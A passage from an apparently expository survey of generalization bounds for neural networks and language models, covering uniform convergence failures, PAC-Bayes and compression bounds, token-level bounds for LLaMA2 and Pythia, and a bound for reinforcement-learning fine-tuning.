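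For a new input with the label +1, the signal adds 4 to the score. The noise adds almost nothing, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the classifier is right. For a training input with the same label, the input's own noise is part of the weights and adds another 32. The twin reverses the noise of every training input and keeps the signal and the label. The score is now 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong. Reversed noise has the same distribution as the original noise, so the twin is just as probable as the training set.

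Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the usual way to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. They built the twin by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on new data was small and kept falling as they added training examples.

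The result applies to particular data distributions and does not show that uniform convergence fails on photographs or text. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay. The argument also needs a two-sided bound, because the loss on the twin is far above the population risk, while a safety guarantee only has to rule out a training loss far below it. A purely one-sided bound would avoid the problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter note that nearly all existing techniques are two-sided, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually look one-sided, have the same problem.

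*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can fail for one algorithm on one distribution without contradicting the older theorem that it is necessary for a classification problem to be learnable, because the theorem is about learnability in general.

### Replies to the argument

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that in such examples no class containing the trained model gives a useful bound. Their proposal is to apply uniform convergence to a stand-in $Q$ that resembles the trained model $\hat h$. On average over training sets, the generalization gap of $\hat h$ is the sum of three terms:

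$$\big[R(\hat h) - R(Q)\big] + \big[R(Q) - \hat R(Q)\big] + \big[\hat R(Q) - \hat R(\hat h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle term, the stand-in's own gap. In the linear example, the stand-in could be the original classifier with its noise weights deleted. It has very few parameters and makes no mistakes, so its gap is easy to bound.

The other two terms need separate arguments, which can require knowledge that a developer doesn't have. For linear regression with more coefficients than examples, Negrea and colleagues use the model that training would have produced from noiseless labels as their stand-in. Nobody can compute that model without knowing the true coefficients. So with this method, uniform convergence can still help explain generalization, but the method doesn't give a bound that one could calculate for a trained network.

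Valle-Pérez and Louis list other ways to avoid this problem. A bound can depend directly on the training set as well as on the trained function, or it can be one-sided, which is possible for models with no training errors.

### Comparing complexity measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large test of whether such measures at least rank networks correctly, using over 10,000 networks. For the main analysis, they trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They trained each to the same loss so that differences in fit would not reveal which networks had larger generalization gaps. They compared the ranking by each measure with the ranking by generalization gap, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement,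 0 for no relation and −1 for complete reversal.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
| Path norm (based on products of weights along each path through the network) | 0.37 |
| Sharpness (how easily small relative changes to the weights raise the training error) | 0.48 |
| The true gap plus a little random noise | 0.71 |

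The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. VC dimension and parameter count did badly mainly because both increase with depth, while deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps.

The positive results have not held up well. In the follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite and colleagues examined 24 measures. Each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined the path norm of a network trained on pictures of clothing. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to a peak of at least 100,000, while the test error barely changed. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it had nearly the same value on three image datasets of very different difficulty.

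### Can any formula be tight everywhere?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better formula could fix this. They proved that when the class of functions is rich enough, no formula based only on the training set, the class and the trained function can be close to the true error across all algorithms and distributions.

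Suppose the table of 2*n* students' birthdays has an entry for everyone, and the *n* entries that can be checked are correct. If whoever filled it in knew all the birthdays, its error rate is 0. If they guessed the entries that can't be checked, the expected error rate is 25%. The formula has the same inputs in both cases, so it gives the same number. Even the best compromise, 12.5%, is off by 12.5 percentage points in each case. Gastpar and colleagues show that errors of about this size or larger occur for a large share of combinations of algorithm and distribution whenever the VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples.

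Full knowledge of the training algorithm does not guarantee a tight bound. When there is too little data to determine the answer, an algorithm must favor certain functions to do well on some problems. It will then return a favored function even when the true function is a different one that also fits the training data. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, no bound can be tight for such an algorithm on every distribution.

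These theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a particular network on particular data. They also don't apply to held-out bounds, which use additional examples. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover and whether tightness across all settings matters. Such tightness matters more for explaining generalization than for deciding whether to release one model.

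### Capacity analysis in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis now recommend treating such quantities as diagnostics for comparing networks and training setups rather than tight guarantees. Theorists who still want guarantees tend to add assumptions, and Gastpar and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new bound should specify the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) take this approach to transformers, the network design behind current language models, in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*. They start from an assumed distribution of text. Without any assumption about structure, learning how the next token depends on the previous two requires a document on the order of $W^2$ tokens long, where $W$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, $W^2$ is 900 million.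 Kong and colleagues instead assume that each token's probability is proportional to the product of two factors, one shared by all documents and one that depends on the context of the particular document. They then prove how a transformer's risk depends on its size, the vocabulary, and the number and length of the documents.

The theorem helps explain how a transformer could pick up the context of a document quickly, but it does not give a numerical limit for any existing model, because it leaves several constants unspecified. Kong and colleagues also say that their distribution is not realistic enough to generate text. In real text, nearly all tokens have a negligible probability of coming next, which their assumptions do not allow.

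The union bound requires no assumptions about how language works, and it can be improved. With 60,000 examples, it is non-vacuous for a network with no training errors if a code fixed in advance can describe the network in fewer than about 173,000 bits. Listing a million parameters takes 32 million bits.

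## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds on image classifiers

The union bound in its simplest form gives every function in the class an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the shares don't have to be equal. Suppose a *prior* $P$, fixed before anyone sees the data, assigns each function $h$ a probability $P(h)$, and $h$ gets the share $\delta P(h)$. The shares still add up to at most δ, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

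$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The penalty now depends on the function's prior probability instead of the number of functions. Any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another provides such a prior, because the values $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is a codeword's length, add up to at most 1 over all codewords. A network with an $L$-bit description can therefore have the prior probability $2^{-L}$, which makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ equal to $L \ln 2$, or about 0.69 per bit. The resulting *compression bound* works for a network of any size that has a short description.

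### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A smooth prior over real-valued weights gives every exact setting of the weights a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by covering a randomized network, which draws its weights from a distribution $Q$ each time it makes a prediction. $Q$ is called the *posterior*. It can depend on the training data in any way, while $P$ cannot depend on them at all. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

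$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

which is 0 if $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates where $P$ is small.

Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for the population risk and training error of the randomized network, both averaged over draws from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n},$$

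where $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. The bound on $R(Q)$ is the largest $p$ that the inequality allows. A simpler but looser version adds the square root of half the right-hand side to $\hat R(Q)$.

The proof starts with a single fixed network $h$, for which the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}$ over training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$. Since $P$ does not depend on the data, the same bound holds after also averaging over networks drawn from $P$. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ alone is then below $2\sqrt n/\delta$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. The proof switches from $P$ to $Q$ using the fact that the mean of any quantity under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ plus the logarithm of the mean of its exponential under $P$.

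If $Q$ puts all its weight on one network with an $L$-bit description, the divergence is $L\ln 2$ and the theorem becomes a compression bound. Lotfi and colleagues also explain the general case in terms of description length. If any network drawn from $Q$ is acceptable, the choice of network can encode a second message, and the penalty is the number of bits needed to describe the network minus the length of that message.

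### Why flat minima lower the penalty

Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean $w_0$ and variance $\lambda$, and the posterior is a normal distribution with mean $w$ and variance $s$. The weight then adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\lambda} + \frac{s}{\lambda} - 1 + \ln\frac{\lambda}{s}\right]$$

to the divergence. The first term is the cost of moving away from the prior mean, and the others are the cost of precision. If the posterior's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, precision costs 1.8 per weight. At nine tenths it costs 0.01. For a million weights, the totals are 1.8 million and about 10,000. With 55,000 training examples, the first is hopeless, while the second allows a bound of around 17% if the randomized network makes no training errors.

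The posterior can be that wide only if the network still fits the training data after large random changes to its weights. This happens when training ends in a *flat minimum*, a region of weight settings where the loss is low throughout. In a sharp minimum, the same changes would raise the training error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997, before PAC-Bayes, that weights in a flat minimum need less precision and therefore a shorter description.

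However, flatness depends on the particular weights as well as on the function they compute. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves every output unchanged but changes how much noise each layer tolerates. Zhang and Louis prove a related result for networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Training with an exponentially growing learning rate can produce the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with far larger weights. Standard PAC-Bayes quantities then grow by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same. The bound remains true, but its value partly reflects the scale of the weights, which is irrelevant to the predictions here.

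### Bounds on randomized networks

Langford and Caruana applied the theorem to neural networks in 2001. Their networks had two hidden units and were trained on several hundred examples. After training, they changed each weight in turn until the training error rose by about one percentage point, and they used the size of the weight change to set the width of the posterior. The bounds were non-vacuous, but they covered only the randomized network.

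This procedure does not work for large networks, because almost any single weight can change a great deal without affecting the training error. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, instead minimized the bound by gradient descent. They first trained networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, and then optimized the mean and variance of every weight, starting from the trained weights. They centered the prior on the random initial weights, so the penalty counted only the distance from those weights.

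The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the randomized networks' test error ranged from 3.2% to 3.5%. For the smallest bound, the network had 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats (about 7,400 bits), and the randomized network's training error was 2.8%. The right-hand side of the theorem is then about 5,154 / 55,000, or 0.094, and solving for $R(Q)$ gives 16.1%. The square-root version would give about 24%.

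When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous. Their method therefore distinguishes training on random labels from training on true ones, which VC dimension cannot do.

The PAC-Bayes bound is a much weaker guarantee than a held-out bound. The ordinary trained networks had test errors of 1.3–1.8%, and 10,000 test images were enough to bound their true error within about half a percentage point of that. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't cover those networks, even though their weights lay close to the center of the posterior, because it limits only the average error of many noisy networks and not the error of any one of them.

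### Bounds on compressed networks

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. They removed many of a trained network's weights, stored the rest at low precision, and used random noise to further reduce the bound's complexity penalty. The compressed description took 358 KB, and the resulting upper bound on the error rate was 96.5%.

Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter descriptions by limiting training from the start. The network's weights are

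$$\theta = \theta_0 + Aw,$$

where the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the random matrix $A$ are fixed in advance and so cost nothing to describe. Training adjusts only the short vector $w$. It also rounds every entry of $w$ to one of a few levels, and common levels get shorter codewords. A vector of 1,000 entries at an average of 2 bits each, with seven levels, takes about 2,200 bits, including the list of levels. If the developer tries several vector lengths or other settings and keeps the best, the description must include that choice too, which adds a few bits.

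The table compares these bounds with those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021), who trained randomized networks by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound. Lotfi and colleagues collected or computed all the figures in the first five rows. The last row shows the test error of ordinary networks for comparison. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results come from experiments in *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026), and the ImageNet results come from experiments in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025).

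| Bound | Model it covers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Compressed, with noise | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Randomized | 21.7% | 90.0% | None |
| The same, with a learned prior | Randomized | 1.5% | 16.7% | None |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| The same, with a learned prior | Compressed | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |
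| Test error, for comparison | Ordinary network | 0.5% | 5.8% | 12–30% |

On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues report a compressed network with a 46.3 KB description and an error bound of 94.1%, slightly above their best. Calculating backward from the bound shows that this network must have misclassified about three quarters of its training images. By the same calculation, the network of Zhou and colleagues misclassified only about a third. Lotfi and colleagues made the description 87% shorter, but the higher training error offset most of the resulting improvement in the bound.

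Zhang and Louis make this objection in general terms. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the compressed network's training error was large and rose toward its test error as they added data. The divergence hardly changed with the amount of data or between the two datasets. They conclude that the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression and does little to explain why the original network generalizes. Although the point about training error stands, the divergence may have stayed flat partly because they fixed the length of $w$, which limits how much the description length can change. Lotfi and colleagues instead choose that length separately for each problem.

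### Priors learned from part of the data

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other examples. A developer can therefore split the training data, train a network on the first part, center the prior on that network, and compute the bound on the second part. As the table shows, this lowers the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6%.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the gain comes essentially from held-out testing, because the second part of the data was not used to train the prior network. If the final network is the same as the prior, the divergence is nearly zero and the theorem reduces to a variant of Hoeffding's inequality on held-out data. They found that their method, when left unconstrained, moved almost all of the learning into the prior. The bound then limits only the small adjustment made afterward.

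More recent experiments had similar results. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on 60–70% of the CIFAR-10 training data, then used the rest to fit a randomized version of the network and bound its error. The bound was 14.0%, with a divergence of only 1.6, while the term for the confidence level was about 10. When they tried compression instead, the adjustment to the trained network took 0.03 KB to describe and improved the network only marginally, if at all.

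A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a true bound on its error, but the bound doesn't have to explain anything. Dziugaite and colleagues showed in 2021 that learning the prior from the first part of the data can tighten certain PAC-Bayes bounds, and that the best such prior is the average posterior that training would produce, given that part. Because the theorem holds for every posterior at once, the developer can continue training on the second part and still have a valid bound, although that part could then no longer serve as a test set.

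The size of this last advantage depends on how much the model can still learn from the second part of the data. On the standard image datasets, that seems to be very little. The advantage was much larger for the language-model judges of Lamb and colleagues, who had about a thousand examples and held out very few of them.

A prior can also be learned from a different dataset. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, their bound on CIFAR-10 error fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. They still used all the CIFAR-10 training images to compute the bound, so it was not equivalent to a test on held-out data, but it doesn't explain what the network learned from ImageNet.

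### Bounds on the unmodified network

A guarantee for a compressed or randomized version of a network is of limited use to someone who wants to deploy the original. Than and Phan propose a bound on the error of the trained network itself. They divide the input space into 200 regions and count the training images in each. The bound is the training error plus terms that depend on these counts, the number of regions and the confidence level. They computed it for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. With their best choice of regions, the lowest bounds were about 30%. One large network with a test error of 20.3% had a bound of 30.0%.

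The theorem cannot be right as it stands. The terms it adds to the training error do not depend on the network, so with randomly placed regions, the bound for each of the 30 networks is its training error plus the same 36.65 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random ImageNet labels and reached a training error of 4.8%. The formula would guarantee that this network has an error of at most about 41.5% on new images, but its actual test error was 99.9%.

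The proof fixes the trained model and then mistakenly treats the training examples in each region as independent draws. They would be independent if the model had been chosen without them, but it was trained on them, so they are not independent given the model. Similarly, if a lookup table of birthdays is built from a sample of students, every student in that sample will match the table.

Bazinet and colleagues take a different route, and theirs is sound. They train a second network, the *surrogate*, for which a good bound is available, and measure how often it disagrees with the original, the target. If the target is wrong on an input and the surrogate is right, the two must have given different answers. So, for a target $f$ and a surrogate $h$,

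$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr\big(f(x) \ne h(x)\big).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the correct labels, so the exact binomial limit can bound it using fresh unlabeled images. The target can be any network, trained in any way, as long as those images were not used in training either network.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8%, the result depended heavily on the surrogate:

| Type of surrogate | Bound on the MNIST target (test error 0.5%) | Bound on the CIFAR-10 target (test error 5.8%) |
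|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Randomized network, learned prior | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compressed network, learned prior | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Network determined by a few selected examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |

A norm-based bound on the same CIFAR-10 network came to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ percent.

Part of the looseness arises because the sum counts a mistake twice when the surrogate is wrong and the target is right, once as an error and once as a disagreement. Even a perfect target would therefore get a bound of at least twice the surrogate's error rate. The CIFAR-10 target's own mistakes lower this minimum a little. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 15% and the target 5.8%, so the two must disagree on at least about 9% of images, and the bound could not have been much below 24%.

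The guarantee for the best surrogate in both columns comes from a held-out test. Bazinet and colleagues used 9,000 unlabeled images to measure disagreement between the surrogate and the target on CIFAR-10. If those images had labels, testing the target on them directly would give a bound of about 6.4% at the same 99% confidence. The surrogate method makes sense when unlabeled images are plentiful but new labels are scarce.

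The disagreement term alone can also bound how much a network's error changes when a developer stores its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. The developer doesn't need to bound the error of either the original network or the lower-precision one. Bazinet and colleagues used this method on two language models that classify product reviews, and showed that 4-bit versions changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

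### Are training-set bounds worth having?

The best argument for training-set bounds is still that they help explain generalization. The error bounds of Lotfi and colleagues vary with the structure of the data, as a theory of generalization should predict. With shuffled labels, they were 100% for every length of $w$. With shuffled pixels, a convolutional network, which is designed to exploit the layout of an image, lost its advantage over a plain one. The bounds were also nearly the same whether training used small random batches (74.7% on CIFAR-10) or all the data at every step (75.3%), which is evidence that generalization doesn't require the randomness of small batches.

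Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge two limits of these bounds. The bounds give better guarantees for smaller networks, although larger ones tend to perform better in practice. They also explain the behavior of substitute networks, which can perform much worse than the originals.

Zhang and Louis prefer the PAC-Bayes bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis tested, which is defined over functions instead of weights. Its penalty depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the whole training set. The bound tracks the true error well but ignores the training algorithm. Calculating it also requires approximating the network as infinitely wide, and it applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may behave differently from the deployed network.

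Setting aside 10,000 MNIST images leaves fewer for training, but it gives an error bound of about 2% on the real network, while the training-set bound is 16% and applies to a noisy version of the network. Data efficiency is a good reason to prefer the training-set bound only when labeled examples are so scarce that giving up even a tenth of them would reduce the network's accuracy.

Training-set bounds have a theoretical advantage in model selection because they hold for every candidate at once, however many the developer tries. A held-out bound needs a correction for the number of candidates, but the correction is small. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points to the held-out error for one model and 2.2 points for the best of a thousand. The penalty in Dziugaite and Roy's best bound was about 13 points. The held-out correction would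 reach that size only if the developer compared an astronomical number of candidates on the same 10,000 examples.

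## Generalization bounds for language models

A compression bound needs a loss with a known range, examples drawn independently, and a model whose description is short compared with the number of examples. Language models break all three conditions because their usual log loss has no upper limit, each token depends on the ones before it, and a model with billions of parameters normally takes billions of bits to describe.

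### Capping the log loss

A single token that a model considers almost impossible can raise its average loss without limit, so no finite sample can rule out a terrible average. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got around this by changing the model slightly. *Prediction smoothing* mixes the model's probabilities $p$ with an even spread over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

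$$p_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss never exceeds $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, this maximum is 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A smaller $\alpha$ adds less to the loss on ordinary tokens but raises the maximum. The developer can pick the best value after training, as long as the model's description includes the choice.

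If the smoothed loss has a range of width $\Delta$, the compression bound for a model with an $L$-bit description becomes

$$R \le \hat R + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for $m$ independent examples. For an error rate $\Delta$ is 1, and here it is about 19 bits, slightly more than the trivial value of 15.6 bits.

### Whole documents as examples

To get independent examples, Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example and averaged the loss over its tokens. Their training set, OpenWebText, has 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. With that many documents, keeping the penalty to 1.5 bits limits the model's description to about 144,000 bits, or one bit for every 860 of the smallest GPT-2's 124 million parameters.

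Lotfi and colleagues reached that level of compression with SubLoRA. LoRA writes the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA also generates the entries of the thin matrices from one short trainable vector, the same technique that compressed the image classifiers. Training GPT-2 this way from random starting weights gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 13.09 for LoRA alone and 70.76 for the ordinary GPT-2.

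This was the first non-vacuous bound for a pretrained language model, but it covers a compressed model that performs poorly. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 1,500 tokens, while the ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits, equivalent to about 20 tokens. The compressed model also often wrote ungrammatical text.

The paper also reports that larger models get better bounds, and concludes that large models do more than repeat their training text. The effect is small. Across five models with 124 to 849 million parameters, the loss bounds differed by at most 0.17 bits, and the bound on the share of wrongly predicted tokens was no better for the largest model than for the smallest. (Only the smallest had a thorough search for good training settings, so the larger ones could probably have done better.)

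### Tokens as examples

Hoeffding's proof uses independence to split the mean of an exponential into one factor per example, but a weaker property is enough. Given any earlier text, the expected loss on the next token minus the actual loss has a mean of zero, so the running total of these differences is a *martingale*. The proof of Azuma's inequality uses Hoeffding's lemma to bound the mean of the last factor given all the earlier tokens, then does the same for the factor before it, and so on back to the first. The resulting bound has the same form as the one for independent examples, except that $m$ is now the number of tokens.

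In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token as a data point, which turned 8 million examples into 9 billion. The model's description can then be over a thousand times longer for the same penalty, so they could use ordinary pretrained models and store the weights at low precision. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, they used 2 bits per weight and the Amber dataset, which has 1.2 trillion tokens.

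| Model | Examples | Bound on loss (bits) | Blind guess (bits) | Bound on share of wrong next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters, SubLoRA | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, 124M | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774M | Tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7B | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70B | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

These are much better numbers for much better models, but they limit a different quantity:

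$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\big|\, x_{<i}\big].$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$ in the training set, and $X_i$ is a fresh draw of the token that follows it. The bound therefore covers new continuations of the training contexts but not new contexts, whereas a document-level bound covers both.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bound still requires generalization, because most contexts allow many continuations and a model that had memorized only one of them would do badly if the continuation were sampled again. This argument is convincing at the start of a sentence, where they found the choice of next token to be especially wide, but weaker in the middle of a word or a famous quotation, where the memorized token is also correct.

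They also report a correlation of 97.9% between this quantity and the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. The correlation uses an estimate of the quantity, made with fresh tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and it does not hold for the bound. As GPT-2 grows from 124 to 774 million parameters, the model improves but its bound rises from 7.6 to 10.5 bits. The bound worsens because it includes a penalty that grows with model size. For LLaMA2, at 2 bits per parameter and a range of about 18 bits, the penalty is 1.1 bits for 7 billion parameters and 3.6 bits for 70 billion, and the larger model's lower training loss does not offset the increase.

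They also tested whether simple word statistics could account for the bound. They computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which use a stored table to predict the next token from the last few. The best chain used only the previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Chains that used more tokens did worse because their tables take so many bits to store. GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits must therefore reflect more than word pairs. However, a version of GPT-2 limited to the four previous tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits, so the ability to use a thousand tokens of context improves the bound by only 0.3 bits.

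Unlike a held-out test, a compression bound on the whole model is valid whether or not the model was trained on the text being evaluated. This is a practical advantage with LLaMA2, because people outside Meta don't know exactly what is in its training data and so can't be sure that a test set is fresh.

### A bound that improves with scale

In the LLaMA2 results, the dataset stayed the same while the model grew, but developers usually increase both together. For a fixed amount of compute, the lowest loss comes from training on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that stays roughly constant as the compute budget grows. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how the bound changes as the model and dataset grow at this ratio.

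They also replaced Azuma's inequality, which assumes that each token's loss could vary across the full range, with a sharper one. Like an earlier inequality by David Freedman, the new one accounts for how much the loss actually varies, and it requires only the training data.

Take a model $h$ with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, and a version $q$ that stores each parameter in $b$ bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a smoothed version of $q$ has a token-level risk $R_{sq}$ that satisfies, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits),

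$$R_{sq} \le \hat R_h + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + (\hat R_q - \hat R_h),$$

$$C = \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2 + \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{|K|}{\delta}.$$

The complexity $C$ is the length of the model's description divided by the number of training tokens. Its second part is negligible ($|K|$ is the number of settings tried when calculating $\Sigma$, which was 1,000). The terms added to the training loss $\hat R_h$ are:

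- $C\ln V$, the complexity times the loss of a blind guess.
- $\Sigma\sqrt C$, where $\Sigma$ reflects how far the loss on each token strays from the loss that the model's own probabilities would predict.
- $\sqrt{2C}$, the cost of smoothing.
- $\hat R_q - \hat R_h$, the rise in training loss from storing the weights at low precision.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 3-bit weights, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. The complexity is $3 \times 0.69 / 20$, which they round to 1/9. With $\Sigma$ and the low-precision cost both around 0.1, the four terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound on the risk is about 3.8, well below the trivial value of about 11. Azuma's inequality would add more than 3 nats for the same model.

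They measured the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved checkpoints. They stored the weights in 4 bits and left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because the conversion did not work for it. The bound fell steadily as the models grew. Since the ratio $N/D$ is constant, so is $C$, and the first and third terms stay at about 2 nats in total. The bound improves because the training loss falls, low precision does less damage to larger models, and $\Sigma$ shrinks as predictions improve. Their fitted curve for $\Sigma$ is $0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$, which stays above the 0.1 used in the worked example, but using 0.3 there would add less than a tenth of a nat.

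If larger models also need fewer bits per parameter, $C$ itself would fall. Finzi and colleagues argue for this by imagining a sender who transmits the training text to a receiver. Both start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes each piece of text using the current model, and then both train on that piece, so they always hold identical copies. At the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model, and the total cost is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the cost of encoding the text with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

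$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(\text{loss on token } k \text{ during training} - \text{loss on token } k \text{ after training}\big).$$

Training loss drops quickly at first and then slowly, so this sum grows more slowly than the dataset. On the Pythia models, it grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It was larger than the 4-bit description at every size tested, but on the fitted trend it would become smaller between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

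This is good evidence that large models contain less information than their size suggests, but it is not a proof. The subtraction requires the length of the shortest encoding of the text given the model, but the model's loss gives the length of only one encoding. If a shorter one exists, the estimate is too low. The bounds based on low-precision weights do not have this problem.

The word "provably" in the paper's title applies to an upper limit on the risk, which the theorem and measurements show falls with scale. They do not show that the generalization gap itself shrinks. Finzi and colleagues note that the real gap is extremely small when a model sees each piece of text only about once, so nearly all of the 1.8 nats is slack. A held-out bound from 10,000 fresh documents, with $\alpha = 0.01$, adds about 0.2 nats to the measured loss and also covers new contexts.

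### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A fine-tuned model is easier to compress because only its change from the starting model has to be described. Zhu and colleagues used this to bound the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning on problems where a program checks each answer. The main new difficulty is that the union bound needs each candidate model to be a fixed function of the random data, but the model samples its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the model.

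The *Gumbel-max trick* separates the randomness from the model. At each step the model gives every token $v$ a score $\ell_v$. Ordinary sampling at temperature $\tau$ turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. One gets exactly the same distribution by adding an independent random number $\xi_v$, from a standard Gumbel distribution, to each scaled score and taking the largest:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\left(\frac{\ell_v}{\tau} + \xi_v\right).$$

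The random numbers can all be drawn before anyone chooses a model. Given a prompt and its random numbers, each model then produces one definite answer. For an $L$-bit update, $m$ training prompts and $n$ sampled answers per prompt, the true accuracy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than the training accuracy minus

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + 2\ln L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

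The term $1/\sqrt n$ accounts for the randomness of the answers. With 64 answers per prompt it adds only an eighth to the penalty.

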